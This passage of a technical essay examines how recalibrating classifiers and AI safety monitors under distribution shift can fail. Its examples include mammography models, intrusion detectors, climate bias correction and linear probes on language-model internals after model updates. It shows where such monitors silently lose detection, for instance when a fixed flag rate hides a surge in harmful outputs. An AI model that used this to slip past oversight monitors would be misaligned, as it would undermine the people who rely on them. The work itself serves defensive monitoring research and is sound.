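Later work on mammography supports both sides. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's model in the background at 12 London screening sites, with a threshold based on data from 2016. The model flagged 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The model's AUC was 0.98, the same as in the older data. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, mainly because of the flag rates, which then fell to 6.7%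 and 10.0%. This adjustment approximated flag-rate matching by hand. Its effect on detection is uncertain because there were only 73 cancers in the whole trial.

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner that fits the referee's objection. They applied a commercial model to 22,673 mammograms from three types of scanner in a Swiss screening programme. Unlike Roschewitz and colleagues, they used the diagnoses to choose the best threshold for each scanner.

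| Scanner | Shared threshold: sensitivity | Shared threshold: specificity | Own threshold: sensitivity | Own threshold: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 90.5% | 76.9% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| GE | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% | 83.1% |
| Philips | 65.7% | 95.4% | 77.1% | 92.0% |

Scores were much lower on the Philips scanner than on the other two. Lowering the threshold caught four more of the 35 cancers but added about 190 false alarms, and sensitivity was still about 11 to 13 percentage points lower than on the other scanners. The gap is uncertain because there were so few cancers, but Blum and colleagues judged performance poor enough to consider not using the model on the Philips scanner. According to the manufacturer, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

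The thresholds chosen using diagnoses flagged 12.9% of Siemens images, 17.2% of GE images and 8.4% of Philips images. Quantile mapping would have given all three scanners the same flag rate. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* also found that the scanner's manufacturer had an extreme effect on the appropriate threshold, and recommends recalibrating after any change of equipment.

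A new scanner and a change in how common cancer is can shift the scores in similar ways. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to tell them apart without labels. One test compares the model's scores with the reference scores, and another compares image features extracted by a separate neural network. If either test finds a shift, the method estimates the new prevalence, resamples the reference set to match it and compares again. If the images no longer differ, this suggests that only prevalence changed. If they still differ, this suggests that the images changed, and if the scores no longer differ, prevalence changed as well.

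In simulated shifts on X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, the method correctly identified a change in prevalence 95% of the time with 1,000 images, a new scanner or imaging site 89% of the time with about 500, and both kinds of change together 85% of the time with 1,000. Comparing the images was essential. On one mammography data set with 250 examinations, testing the scores alone detected only a quarter of the scanner changes, while most of the image-based tests detected at least 80%. But identifying a scanner change doesn't show that the ROC curve stayed the same, so a scanner like the Philips one could pass this check and still be unsuitable for mapping.

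### Mapping a detector's inputs

The mapping can also go wrong when an operator applies it to a model's inputs instead of its scores. Ahmed, Rahaman and colleagues (2026), in *The dashboard says “perfect”*, tested this on network intrusion detectors, which classify connections as harmless or as a type of attack. They used two public collections of test traffic, recorded in 2017 and 2018. They trained detectors on each year and tested them on the other, without using labels from the test year to train, adapt or choose a model.

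The detectors use 77 features of each connection, such as packet counts and the times between packets. Quantile alignment gives each feature its own quantile map from the test year to the training year. Each map is increasing, but together they can change the order of the final scores. Suppose a detector adds two features. Connection A has values 3 and 0, and connection B has 1 and 1, so A scores higher, 3 to 2. If the maps halve the first feature and double the second, A scores 1.5 and B scores 2.5. The proof that mapping leaves the ROC curve unchanged therefore doesn't apply, and alignment might make the ranking better or worse.

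It did both. The next table gives results for a detector built from decision trees, averaged over three runs. Macro-F1 averages F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, over the seven classes, so a rare attack type counts as much as harmless traffic. The attack rows give the share of each type that the detector identified correctly.

| | Trained on 2017, tested on 2018: raw | Aligned | Trained on 2018, tested on 2017: raw | Aligned |
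|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.318 | 0.424 | 0.372 | 0.226 |
| Harmless traffic wrongly flagged | 1.5% | 5.0% | 6.9% | 23.2% |
| Botnet traffic | 0% | 0% | 18.7% | 0% |
| Password guessing, FTP | 3.6% | 56.9% | 33.1% | 60.5% |
| Password guessing, SSH | 33.4% | 0% | 78.3% | 48.7% |
| Distributed denial of service | 60.4% | 70.3% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Denial of service | 48.5% | 85.1% | 17.9% | 11.5% |
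| Web attacks | 2.1% | 4.0% | 5.6% | 7.8% |

On the 2018 traffic, alignment raised the average detection rate across the six attack types from 25% to 36%, but false positives more than tripled. The detector started catching most FTP password guessing but stopped catching any SSH password guessing. On the 2017 traffic, the average detection rate fell from 26% to 21% and false positives again more than tripled, so both errors got worse, which can't happen with a single increasing map of a monitor's scores.

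Ahmed and colleagues tested sixteen methods and combinations, and none beat the raw decision-tree detector in both directions. Two combinations of quantile alignment with further adaptation did beat their other raw detector, a neural network, in both directions, but on the 2017 traffic they led by only 0.02 to 0.03 in macro-F1, less than the researchers consider meaningful.

### Why aligning the inputs failed

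In a control experiment, Ahmed and colleagues made two artificial "years" that differed only by a scale factor, and replaced each feature with its rank within its own year. Like quantile alignment, ranking removes any distortion of a single feature that preserves the order of its values. Macro-F1 rose from 0.10 to 1.00. On real traffic from 2018, ranking gave a macro-F1 of 0.065, compared with 0.318 for the raw features.

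The real years differed in two further ways, the first of which was the mix of traffic. In the samples, 45% of connections were harmless in 2017 and 29% in 2018, so a given rank did not mean the same thing in both years. If a feature is higher for every attack than for any harmless connection, the top 71% of its 2018 values belong to attacks. A map from 2017 to 2018 then gives attack-like values to the top 71% of 2017 connections. Only 55% of all 2017 connections are attacks, so more than a third of the harmless traffic ends up looking like an attack. A map from 2018 to 2017 makes some attacks look harmless. The difference in mix may explain why false positives rose so much more on the 2017 traffic, though Ahmed and colleagues did not test this.

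The attacks had also changed, because attackers in the two test networks used different tools for denial of service and for guessing passwords. In an exploratory plot of the features, botnet and FTP attacks from 2018 overlapped with harmless traffic from 2017. Matching each feature's overall distribution can't separate them again, because it uses no information about which connections are attacks. Mapping the final scores would not have helped either, because the scores for attacks had moved relative to those for harmless traffic.

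A standard correction for a changed traffic mix failed for the same reason. It assumes that each type of traffic looks as it did before and that only the proportions have changed. It starts from the old proportions, uses the detector's predictions to estimate new ones, adjusts the predictions to fit them and repeats until the estimates settle. For 2018 it estimated that 75% of the traffic was harmless, when the true share was 29%. It put botnet attacks at 1% and both kinds of password guessing at about zero, when each made up 14%. The detector had misclassified many attacks as harmless, so the correction estimated that attacks had become rare. It lowered macro-F1 from 0.318 to 0.295 on the 2018 traffic and from 0.372 to 0.220 on the 2017 traffic.

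Ahmed and colleagues suggest using such an estimate as a low-effort test. If the estimate is badly wrong, the types of traffic no longer look as they did, and the correction is unsafe. But an operator needs some independent knowledge of the true mix to recognise a bad estimate.

### Accuracy estimates that favoured a blind model

An operator without labels who tries several corrections and keeps the one with the best estimated accuracy may end up with one that catches no attacks. Ahmed and colleagues tested two common accuracy estimates, and both favoured a neural network, trained on ranks and ratios of the features, that classified every connection as harmless.

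Average thresholded confidence is one way to estimate a model's accuracy on new data. It uses labelled data from the training year to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of predictions above the threshold equals the model's accuracy. If the model is 95% accurate, for example, 95% of its predictions are above the threshold. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of predictions above the same threshold. The blind model was more than 99% confident about every connection, so its estimated accuracy was 100%. Its true accuracy was 28.5% on the 2018 traffic and 44.9% on the 2017 traffic, which is the share of harmless connections in each year.

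The other estimate is how often two separately trained models agree. It assumes that the models make different mistakes, but when both label nearly everything harmless, they agree almost all the time. The blind model had the highest agreement of any candidate, at 88% to 93%. Quantile alignment can also raise agreement, because it pushes both models' inputs towards the same distribution. After alignment, the decision-tree detector agreed with the neural network more often on the 2017 traffic, although it had become less accurate.

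In twelve selection trials, the confidence estimate never picked the best model and picked a blind one six times. Agreement picked the best model twice and a blind one three times.

One label-free signal, the detector's abstention rate, did respond to the shift in every trial. Ahmed and colleagues let the detector abstain unless its confidence met the standard for exactly one class, with each class's standard set in the training year. It was expected to abstain on about 10% of connections from that year. On the other year's traffic, the raw decision-tree detector abstained on 42% to 85%. All twelve trials involved a large shift, so they don't show how often the signal would raise a false alarm over a harmless change.

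The signal is also a poor guide to whether the remaining decisions are safe. On the 2018 traffic, the detector was 98% accurate on the small share of connections it still classified. On the 2017 traffic, it classified almost half of the connections and was only 42% accurate on those. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that an operator has to obtain some new labels after a change this large, and that the useful question is how few are enough.

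## What if harmful outputs become more or less common?

Quantile mapping keeps the flag rate constant. If harmful outputs become more common, it raises the threshold and the monitor misses a larger share of them. If they become rarer, it only adds a few false alarms. Unlabelled scores don't show whether a rise in flags comes from more harm or from a change in the monitor. To find out, an operator needs some labels, or at least a fixed set of cases to rescore.

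### A surge under a fixed flag rate

Let π be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. As in the first section,

flag rate = πd + (1 − π)f

Mapping new scores onto the reference distribution keeps this sum at its validation value. If π rises, the threshold must therefore rise too, to lower d and f.

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 80% of those and flags 1% of the rest, which makes 80 hits and 999 false alarms, or 1,079 flags. Later, 2,000 of every 100,000 outputs are harmful, but the monitor works as before. With the old threshold, it would raise 2,580 flags, 1,600 of them hits. Quantile mapping would keep the total at 1,079, so the monitor could catch at most 54% of the harmful outputs, even if every flag were right.

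The real figure is lower because some flags are still wrong. The next table assumes that harmful and harmless scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

| Harmful outputs per 100,000 | Flags, old threshold | Hits, old threshold | Hits, mapped | False alarms, mapped | Detection rate, mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,079 | – |
| 100 | 1,079 | 80 | 80 | 999 | 80% |
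| 500 | 1,395 | 400 | 381 | 698 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 1,790 | 800 | 694 | 385 | 69% |
| 2,000 | 2,580 | 1,600 | 1,003 | 76 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 4,000 | 1,075 | 4 | 22% |

With 2,000 harmful outputs, the mapped monitor misses 997 instead of 400. Reviewers may not notice, because their queue is the same length and the false alarm ratio has dropped from 93% to 7%, which looks like an improvement.

The mapping also moves the threshold in the wrong direction. By the formula from the second section, loosening the old threshold slightly would add about 95 false alarms per extra hit before the surge, but only about 5 during it. An operator who was willing to accept 95 should therefore flag more outputs during the surge. The mapping instead makes the threshold so strict that loosening it slightly would add only one false alarm for every three extra hits.

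If harmful outputs disappear, all 1,079 flags fall on harmless ones. The false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.08%, which is 79 extra false alarms. The effect is small because the mapping adds only enough flags to replace the 80 hits that no longer occur. The new rate is f + π(d − f), so the increase can't exceed the old base rate, π. The effect of a surge in harmful outputs isn't limited in this way, because a base rate of 0.1% can multiply many times over.

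The asymmetry depends on harmful cases being rare in the reference distribution. If an operator validated the same monitor on a benchmark where half the cases are harmful, the monitor would flag 40.5% of the benchmark. After mapping live scores onto the benchmark scores, it would flag about 40% of all live outputs from the first day.

### One set of scores, several explanations

An operator who sees flags rise from 1,079 to 2,580 can't tell from the scores alone whether to keep the threshold or move it, because different numbers of harmful outputs can produce exactly the same scores.

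One possibility is label shift, in which harmful outputs become more common but each class keeps its old score distribution. Another is covariate shift, in which high scores become more common but an output with a given score is as likely to be harmful as before. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes these as the two most important types of shift. A third possibility is that 1,900 outputs now come from a new, harmless source, such as novelists writing crime scenes, and the monitor scores them just like harmful ones.

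| Explanation | Harmful outputs | Old threshold: hits | Old threshold: false alarms | Mapped: hits | Mapped: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 2,000 | 1,600 | 980 | 1,003 | 76 |
| Covariate shift | about 670 | 650 | 1,930 | 590 | 490 |
| Harmless lookalikes | 100 | 80 | 2,500 | 50 | 1,029 |

All three rows describe the same 100,000 scores. With the lookalikes, mapping brings the false-positive rate back to about 1%, but detection falls to 50% because the higher threshold also excludes some harmful outputs.

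Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if we know everything about the old labelled data and the full distribution of the new unlabelled inputs, we can work out a classifier's new accuracy only if our assumptions about the shift determine the probability of each label for every input. In an example with two normal distributions, label shift and covariate shift produce identical unlabelled data but different error rates, so no method can be right about both. The proof covers inputs of any kind, so replacing the scores with the full text of each output doesn't remove the problem.

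*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) has a related result for classifiers that return a set of possible labels and must include the correct one at a stated rate within every class. Two situations can have the same unlabelled data even though meeting that rate in one requires the classifier to include labels that are unnecessary in the other.

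Statistical alarms for drift have the same ambiguity. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested an alarm that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions). Across four safety classifiers, it detected 86.8% of the shifts. But Leong points out that the alarm responded to the share of harmful prompts as well as to their wording, because the reference prompts were benign and the shifted ones were mostly harmful.

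It would probably miss the surge in the example. A twentyfold rise from 0.1% to 2% moves the statistic by only about 0.017, while two samples of 100 scores must differ by about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level.

Reading a few flagged outputs is far more informative. At the old threshold, 62% of flags are correct under label shift, 25% under covariate shift and 3% with the lookalikes. In a random sample of 20 flags, a reviewer would expect to find about 12 harmful outputs in the first case, 5 in the second and 1 in the third. The operator should draw this sample before applying any map, so that it includes the flags the map would remove.

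### Knowing the base rate is not enough

The number of harmful outputs doesn't determine how many of them a monitor catches. Suppose an audit has established that exactly 1,000 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, and the monitor gave 1,000 outputs a high score, 2,000 a medium score and the rest a low score. Flagging the high scores catches every harmful output if they all have high scores, but only half of them if 500 have high scores, 300 medium and 200 low.

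The bank in Tasche's example from the previous section has the same problem. It could multiply all its old default probabilities by a constant and cap them at 100%, or it could assume label shift and apply a formula that is popular in credit risk. If the base rate changes from p to q, that formula is

new odds = old odds × [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

If harmful outputs rise from 0.1% to 2% of all outputs, adjusting for the new rate multiplies each output's odds of being harmful by 20.4, which raises a 5% chance to 52%.

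The choice of method matters in practice. In the same example, the average square root of the default probabilities, a stand-in for the formulas that set a bank's minimum capital, ranged from 0.132 to 0.192 across methods. Among the methods that also kept the AUC the same, it still ranged from 0.179 to 0.192.

The label-shift formula averaged 6% and was the only one of eight methods that clearly missed the 5% target. Its assumption was false, because no mixture of the old defaulting and solvent borrowers could have produced the new distribution of grades. A gap like this is a useful warning, but an operator can see it only with an independent estimate of the base rate.

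*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) studies a weaker assumption than pure label shift, under which a label shift can combine with a covariate shift. This assumption is more realistic, but it allows too many possible shifts for unlabelled data to identify which one has occurred. With no assumption at all, Tasche writes, meaningful prediction of the new labels or their distribution "is not feasible".

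### Estimating the new base rate from the flags

If label shift does hold, the flag-rate identity gives the new base rate directly:

π = (flag rate − f) / (d − f)

In the surge, the formula gives (0.0258 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.02, which is correct. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. Machine-learning researchers know it as adjusted classify and count. Moreo says that Lipton, Wang and Smola later rediscovered it as black-box shift estimation in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018).

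Lipton and colleagues had medical diagnosis in mind. Diseases cause symptoms, so an outbreak increases the number of people with the disease but leaves each patient's symptoms much the same. Their method works even with a biased or inaccurate classifier. With two classes, it only requires that the detection rate differ from the false-positive rate.

The assumption is riskier for a monitor because attackers who cause a surge may use new methods, and new harmless users can look like attackers. With the lookalikes in the example, the formula still estimates 2,000 harmful outputs, twenty times too many. If scores drift down and the flag rate falls to 0.5%, the formula gives a base rate of −0.6%, which at least shows that something is wrong.

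The formula is also sensitive to small errors in f when harm is rare. The next table shows its estimates when the operator's value for f is slightly off and the true value is 1%.

| Value used for f | Estimate with 100 harmful outputs | Estimate with 2,000 harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 226 | 2,124 |
| 1.0% | 100 | 2,000 |
| 1.1% | −27 | 1,876 |

The estimate can therefore reveal a large surge but is nearly useless for tracking ordinary levels of harm. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also notes that a poor monitor makes the estimate unstable, because the denominator is Youden's index.

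No formula can recover the true defect rate when a monitor flags nothing. This happened on one data set in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines language-model judges that check automated transaction agents and catch only about a fifth of the defects. In the paper's illustrative calculation, if a judge with that detection rate reports a defect in one case in ten, the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 56%.

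Results in medicine are more encouraging. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) studied 30 image-classification tasks and found that ignoring a change in disease frequency can badly damage both calibration and the choice of threshold. It also found that researchers could estimate the new frequency accurately without new labels. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) adds theoretical support for the robustness of a maximum-likelihood version of the correction. That robustness has limits. For the intrusion detectors in the previous section, a similar method estimated that 75% of traffic was harmless, when the correct figure was 29%.

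When flags rise, quantile mapping treats the whole rise as drift and moves the threshold, while label-shift correction treats it all as a change in the base rate. An operator could estimate the base rate with the label-shift formula, resample the reference set to match it and then fit a map, as the breast-screening researchers suggest for a known difference in prevalence. But if the estimate comes from the current flag rate, the resampled set will have that same flag rate, and the map will leave the threshold unchanged even if the monitor has drifted.

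### Measuring the base rate separately

The social network Pinterest avoids this circularity by labelling a random sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the daily share of views that went to content that breaks a given policy. The system uses scores from existing safety models to sample popular and risky-looking items more often, then weights each item to cancel its extra chance of selection. If the scores drift, the estimate can become less precise, but not biased.

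A language model labels the sampled items. When the true rate is 0.1%, even a 0.1% false-positive rate makes about half of its positive labels wrong. Dobi and colleagues therefore label the same items again and send the most influential positives to human experts before they accept a sudden rise as real. They also re-estimate the labeller's error rates on current data.

An operator with such an estimate can resample the reference set without circularity. For the surge, a reference set with 2% harmful cases has a flag rate of 2.58%, so the map doesn't change the threshold. With the lookalikes, the measured base rate is still 0.1%, and the map raises the threshold, which brings the false alarm rate back to about 1%. This doesn't restore detection, because the lookalikes have changed the ROC curve.

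Comparing the inputs as well as the scores provides further evidence. Roschewitz and colleagues' method for identifying the type of shift in medical images, described in the previous section, uses both. The scores are needed because a test on image features alone can miss changes in prevalence. On 1,000 chest X-rays, such a test detected every change of scanner and of patients' sex but only 65% of prevalence changes.

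The equivalent for a monitor would be to compare numerical representations of the outputs' text, which might differ between crime novels and real requests for help with a crime even if their scores are the same. The medical results may not carry over, because the prevalence changes were much larger than those a monitor has to detect. Pneumonia, for example, rose from 4% of the X-rays to 20% or 30%. The method also assumes label shift when estimating prevalence, so a surge of an unfamiliar type of harm could make its estimates wrong.

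Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a label-free signal on that kind of surge. Their system estimates how likely each decision of a safety classifier is to be correct and uses those estimates to detect drift. In a dedicated test, it detected all ten simulated attack campaigns, each from a category of harm left out of the system's training. After detecting drift, the system tries to repair itself using a limited number of new labels, and retrains the classifier only if that fails.

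### How climate researchers preserve a trend

Climate researchers have a similar problem with projections. They fit a quantile map on past decades and apply it to a simulated future in which heavy rain is more common. The mapping can distort the increase they want to study.

Standard quantile mapping fits both distributions on past data only, so it preserves an increase in harmful outputs but changes its size. *Bias correction can modify climate model simulated precipitation changes* (Maurer and Pierce, 2014) illustrates this with invented rainfall data in which the model has the right mean but a standard deviation 30% too small. The model projects a 40% rise in mean rainfall, which mapping turns into a 56% rise. The model's values are too close together, so the mapping spreads them out and enlarges the trend as well. If the model had too much variance, mapping would reduce the trend.

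In real simulations for the United States, Maurer and Pierce found that quantile mapping sometimes altered the simulated change between two periods by as much as the change itself. This brought it closer to the observed change in some places and further away in others, so they saw no systematic harm.

Detrended quantile mapping protects the trend in the mean. It divides future values by the projected change in the mean, maps them, and multiplies the change back in. Quantile delta mapping, which Cannon, Sobie and Murdock (2015), in *Bias Correction of GCM Precipitation by Quantile Mapping*, developed from earlier methods, does the same for every quantile:

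τ = F_future(x)

Δ = x / F_past⁻¹(τ)

x′ = F_observed⁻¹(τ) × Δ

The first line finds the rank τ of a simulated future value among all the simulated future values. The second divides that value by the simulated past value of the same rank to get the projected change, Δ. The third multiplies the observed past value of the same rank by Δ. In the paper's example, a simulated rainfall of 36.5 is at the 99th percentile of the model's future. The model's past 99th percentile is 28.5, so Δ is 1.28. The observed past 99th percentile is 22.6, so the corrected value is 22.6 × 1.28 = 28.9.

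For temperature, researchers add the change instead of multiplying by it. Lehner and colleagues give an example with three summer temperatures in degrees Celsius:

| | Cool day | Middling day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed past | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Simulated past | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Simulated future | 25 | 35 | 36 |
| Future after standard mapping | 22.5 | 33 | 34 |
| Future after quantile delta mapping | 25 | 30 | 34 |

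The model projects warming of 5, 5 and 4 degrees. Standard mapping changes this to 2.5, 8 and 4 degrees relative to the observed past, while quantile delta mapping keeps the model's 5, 5 and 4.

Cannon and colleagues compared the three methods on projections for Canada from three global climate models under high emissions. They looked at the heaviest daily precipitation expected once in 20 years. By the 2080s, the largest increase anywhere was 117% in the raw projections, 573% after standard mapping, 241% after detrended mapping and 138% after quantile delta mapping.

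A test on historical years left out of the fitting would not have revealed the difference. The three methods performed about equally well on those years, because the climate had changed little compared with its natural variability. An operator who tests a remapped monitor only while the base rate is stable could be falsely reassured in the same way.

A correction should preserve a trend only if the trend is believable. Cannon and colleagues claim only that a statistical correction shouldn't accidentally alter climate models' projections, not that the projections are realistic. Lehner and colleagues add that if a model has large errors in its weather patterns, preserving its trend may amplify the bias.

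### A fixed set of cases for a monitor

A climate researcher runs the same model for the past and the future, so the difference between the two simulations comes from the simulated climate, not the software. When a monitor's scores change, however, the monitor and the traffic may both have changed. An operator can separate the two effects by rescoring a fixed set of cases after every update. Because the cases are the same, any change in their scores comes from the monitor.

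The operator then fits the map from new scores to old ones on the fixed set alone, and applies it to live traffic. Suppose harmful outputs rise from 100 to 2,000 just as an update cubes every score, as in the previous section's example. The map still turns 0.216 back into 0.60, so it restores the old threshold and produces the correct 2,580 flags on live traffic. A map fitted on live traffic would produce 1,079. Shire and Kim's quantile transfer already works this way, since it scores the same prompts before and after an update.

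Using the quantile delta formula itself would be a mistake here. Lehner and colleagues explain that standard mapping assumes a model's error depends on the value, whereas quantile delta mapping assumes it depends on the value's rank in its own period. An update's effect on an output's score doesn't depend on how many other outputs are harmful, so the error depends on the value. In the cubing example, suppose the top 2.58% of the old reference scores began at 0.50, which becomes 0.125 after the update. During the surge, a score of 0.216 would have that rank, and the formula would correct it to 0.50 × 0.216 / 0.125 = 0.86 instead of 0.60. The monitor would then flag too many outputs.

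The fixed set needs harmful cases as well as harmless ones, or the operator can't check that an update changed the scores of both by the same function. The set also goes out of date as users and attackers change, and a map fitted on old cases may not suit new ones. For a short time after an update, an operator could run both versions of the monitor on live traffic to get two scores for each current output.

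Rescoring the fixed set doesn't show whether new traffic is harmful. When the harmless lookalikes raise false alarms from 999 to 2,500, the monitor hasn't changed, so the fixed set's scores stay the same and the map does nothing. The scores also stay the same during a real surge in harmful outputs. If flags rise and the fixed set's scores don't, the traffic has changed, and someone has to read a sample of the flagged outputs to find out how.

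## What happens when monitors of language models are recalibrated?

When developers update a language model, a monitor that reads the model's internal states may start to flag many more harmless prompts, or far fewer, even though it ranks prompts almost as well as before. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brings the false-positive rate back to its target without new labels, but does not guarantee the old detection rate. After the update that raised false positives the most, the recalibrated monitor's detection rate was slightly lower than before the update.

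### Sixteen updates under a frozen probe

Shire and Kim kept a probe and its threshold fixed while they replaced the language model underneath. The probe takes the model's internal numbers at one layer, averages them over the tokens of the prompt and combines them into a score:

score = b + Σ wⱼ(hⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ

Each hⱼ is one of these averaged numbers, or features. Its mean mⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ come from the training prompts, half of which are harmful, and logistic regression fits the weights wⱼ and the constant b. The threshold is the lowest score reached by at most 1% of the prompts in a separate harmless set. An update changes only the features, but this can change every score.

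The study covers 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters. Of the seven updates in the first phase, six go from a base model to its instruction-tuned version and one goes from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Shire and Kim ran two of the seven on a second set of prompts, which makes nine tests. The second phase adds nine updates, nearly all of them to models that already follow instructions. In each of the 18 tests, the researchers trained five versions of the probe and split the harmless prompts 1,000 ways, using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it.

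| Change in false-positive rate | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| At least doubled | 8 | 2 |
| Fell by at least half | 0 | 1 |
| Smaller change | 1 | 6 |

The AUC moved by at most 0.0058 in any test. The two phases also differ in prompt format (raw text in the first, mostly each model's own chat format in the second), so the table can't show that updates to base models are riskier. However, Shire and Kim cite an anonymous submission from October 2026, *The Base Case*, which found that a threshold moved less when the updated model had already been through post-training.

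In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while detection rose from 40% to 79%. Detection rose in all ten tests where false positives at least doubled, so an operator who tracked only detection would have seen each of these updates as an improvement. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, the worst update would add about 40 hits and 14,100 false alarms per 100,000 prompts, or roughly 360 false alarms per extra hit.

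Drift changes the false-positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. With a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, the rate doubled or halved in only six of the 18 tests, and the largest rise was about fivefold instead of fifteenfold. The same pattern appears if harmless scores are normally distributed and all rise by half a standard deviation. A false-positive rate of 5% becomes 12.6%, a rate of 1% becomes 3.4%, and a rate of 0.1% becomes 0.48%, almost five times its target. Monitors for rare harms usually need strict thresholds, so the same drift affects them more.

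### A shift and a stretch

Shire and Kim found that two properties of the harmless scores, their mean and their standard deviation, account for most of the change. Their two-moment model takes each old score x and predicts the new one:

x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. This is the parametric quantile map from the first section, which here maps the old scores to the new ones. The model then counts how many predicted scores reach the old threshold.

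Before they had any test scores from the second phase, the researchers predicted that the model would come within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in the false-positive rate in at least 80% of 63 cases (nine updates at seven layers each). It did so in 90.5%. Many of the 63 cases were easy because the rate had hardly changed. In the 22 cases where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model succeeded in 17, while a version with only the shift succeeded in nine.

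The model uses scores from after the update, so it explains the change but does not forecast it. It also leaves out harmful prompts. An increasing map can undo a shift and a stretch of the harmless scores, but recovery is exact only if the harmful scores moved in the same way.

### Four repairs

Shire and Kim tested several repairs that need no new labels. The table gives the resulting false-positive rates in the nine first-phase tests, where the target was 1%.

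| Repair | Reference prompts | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | 1,000 stored harmless prompts | 0.98–1.02% |
| Re-set the threshold | 1,000 fresh harmless prompts | 0.96–1.02% |
| Quantile transfer | 1,000 unlabelled prompts, 1% of them harmful | 0.98–1.09% |
| Restandardisation | The probe's training prompts, half of them harmful | 1.01–1.71% |
| Restandardisation | Unlabelled prompts, 1% of them harmful | 4.7–24.4% |
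| Realignment | 1,000 stored harmless prompts | Below 0.67% or above 1.5% in at least six of nine tests |

**Re-setting the threshold.** The operator runs the stored harmless prompts through the updated model, sorts their scores and moves the threshold to the lowest score that at most 1% of them reach. The probe stays as it was. Afterwards the probe caught between 35% and 72% of harmful prompts, depending on the test. The update with the largest rise in false positives, from Mistral-7B's base version to its instruction-tuned one, also lost the most detection:

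| Detection rate | Aegis 2.0 prompts | WildGuardMix prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 39.6% | 71.3% |
| After the update, old threshold | 79.1% | 89.4% |
| After the update, new threshold | 35.1% | 62.6% |

In the other seven tests, detection was close to or above its old level. In the WildGuardMix column, the AUC fell only from 0.970 to 0.967, but detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell by almost nine percentage points. This is a real example of a point from the breast-screening section.

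In all nine of these tests the update had raised false positives, so recalibration mostly removed flags. The Mistral update that halved detection, in the second phase, had instead lowered the false-positive rate to around 0.05%, so returning to 1% would mean about 20 times as many false alarms. Its AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, which suggests that recalibration could recover much of the lost detection, though perhaps not all of it, given the WildGuardMix result.

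**Quantile transfer**, the direct counterpart of quantile mapping, keeps the threshold at the same rank among the scores of unlabelled prompts before and after the update. When the share of harmful prompts did not change, the false-positive rate ended close to 1%. Detection should then be about the same as after a re-set, because both repairs put the threshold at nearly the same point on the new ROC curve.

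Shire and Kim also raised the share of harmful prompts from 1% in the first set of scores to 5% in the second, much like the surge in the previous section. The false-positive rate fell to between 0.12% and 0.31%, and detection fell to 21–23% on the Aegis prompts and about 32% on WildGuardMix. When a quarter of the later prompts were harmful, the probe caught at most 7% of the harmful ones.

The flag rate sets that ceiling. On WildGuardMix, the probe originally caught about 70% of harmful prompts and flagged 1% of harmless ones, so when 1% of prompts were harmful, it flagged about 1.7% of all prompts. If the flag rate stays at 1.7% when 25% of prompts are harmful, the probe can catch at most 1.7/25, or 6.8%, of the harmful ones, even if every flag is correct. The measured detection rates were 6.6% and 6.1%. An operator can avoid this problem by scoring a fixed set of prompts with both models,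 as in the previous section.

Quantile mapping also has a parametric version, which keeps the threshold the same number of standard deviations from the mean. Shire and Kim tried it on a different kind of monitor, which scores a prompt by its similarity to stored examples. With Qwen2.5 as the underlying model, detection fell to between 0 and 0.3% at most layers. With Mistral, the false-positive rate rose to between 3 and 55 times its target. The mean and standard deviation seem to describe the linear probe's scores well enough, but not those of every monitor.

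In restandardisation, the operator keeps the weights and threshold but re-estimates each feature's mean and standard deviation on the updated model. This worked fairly well on the original training prompts, but on ordinary traffic it was worse than no repair in eight of nine tests, because that traffic has far fewer harmful prompts than the training set.

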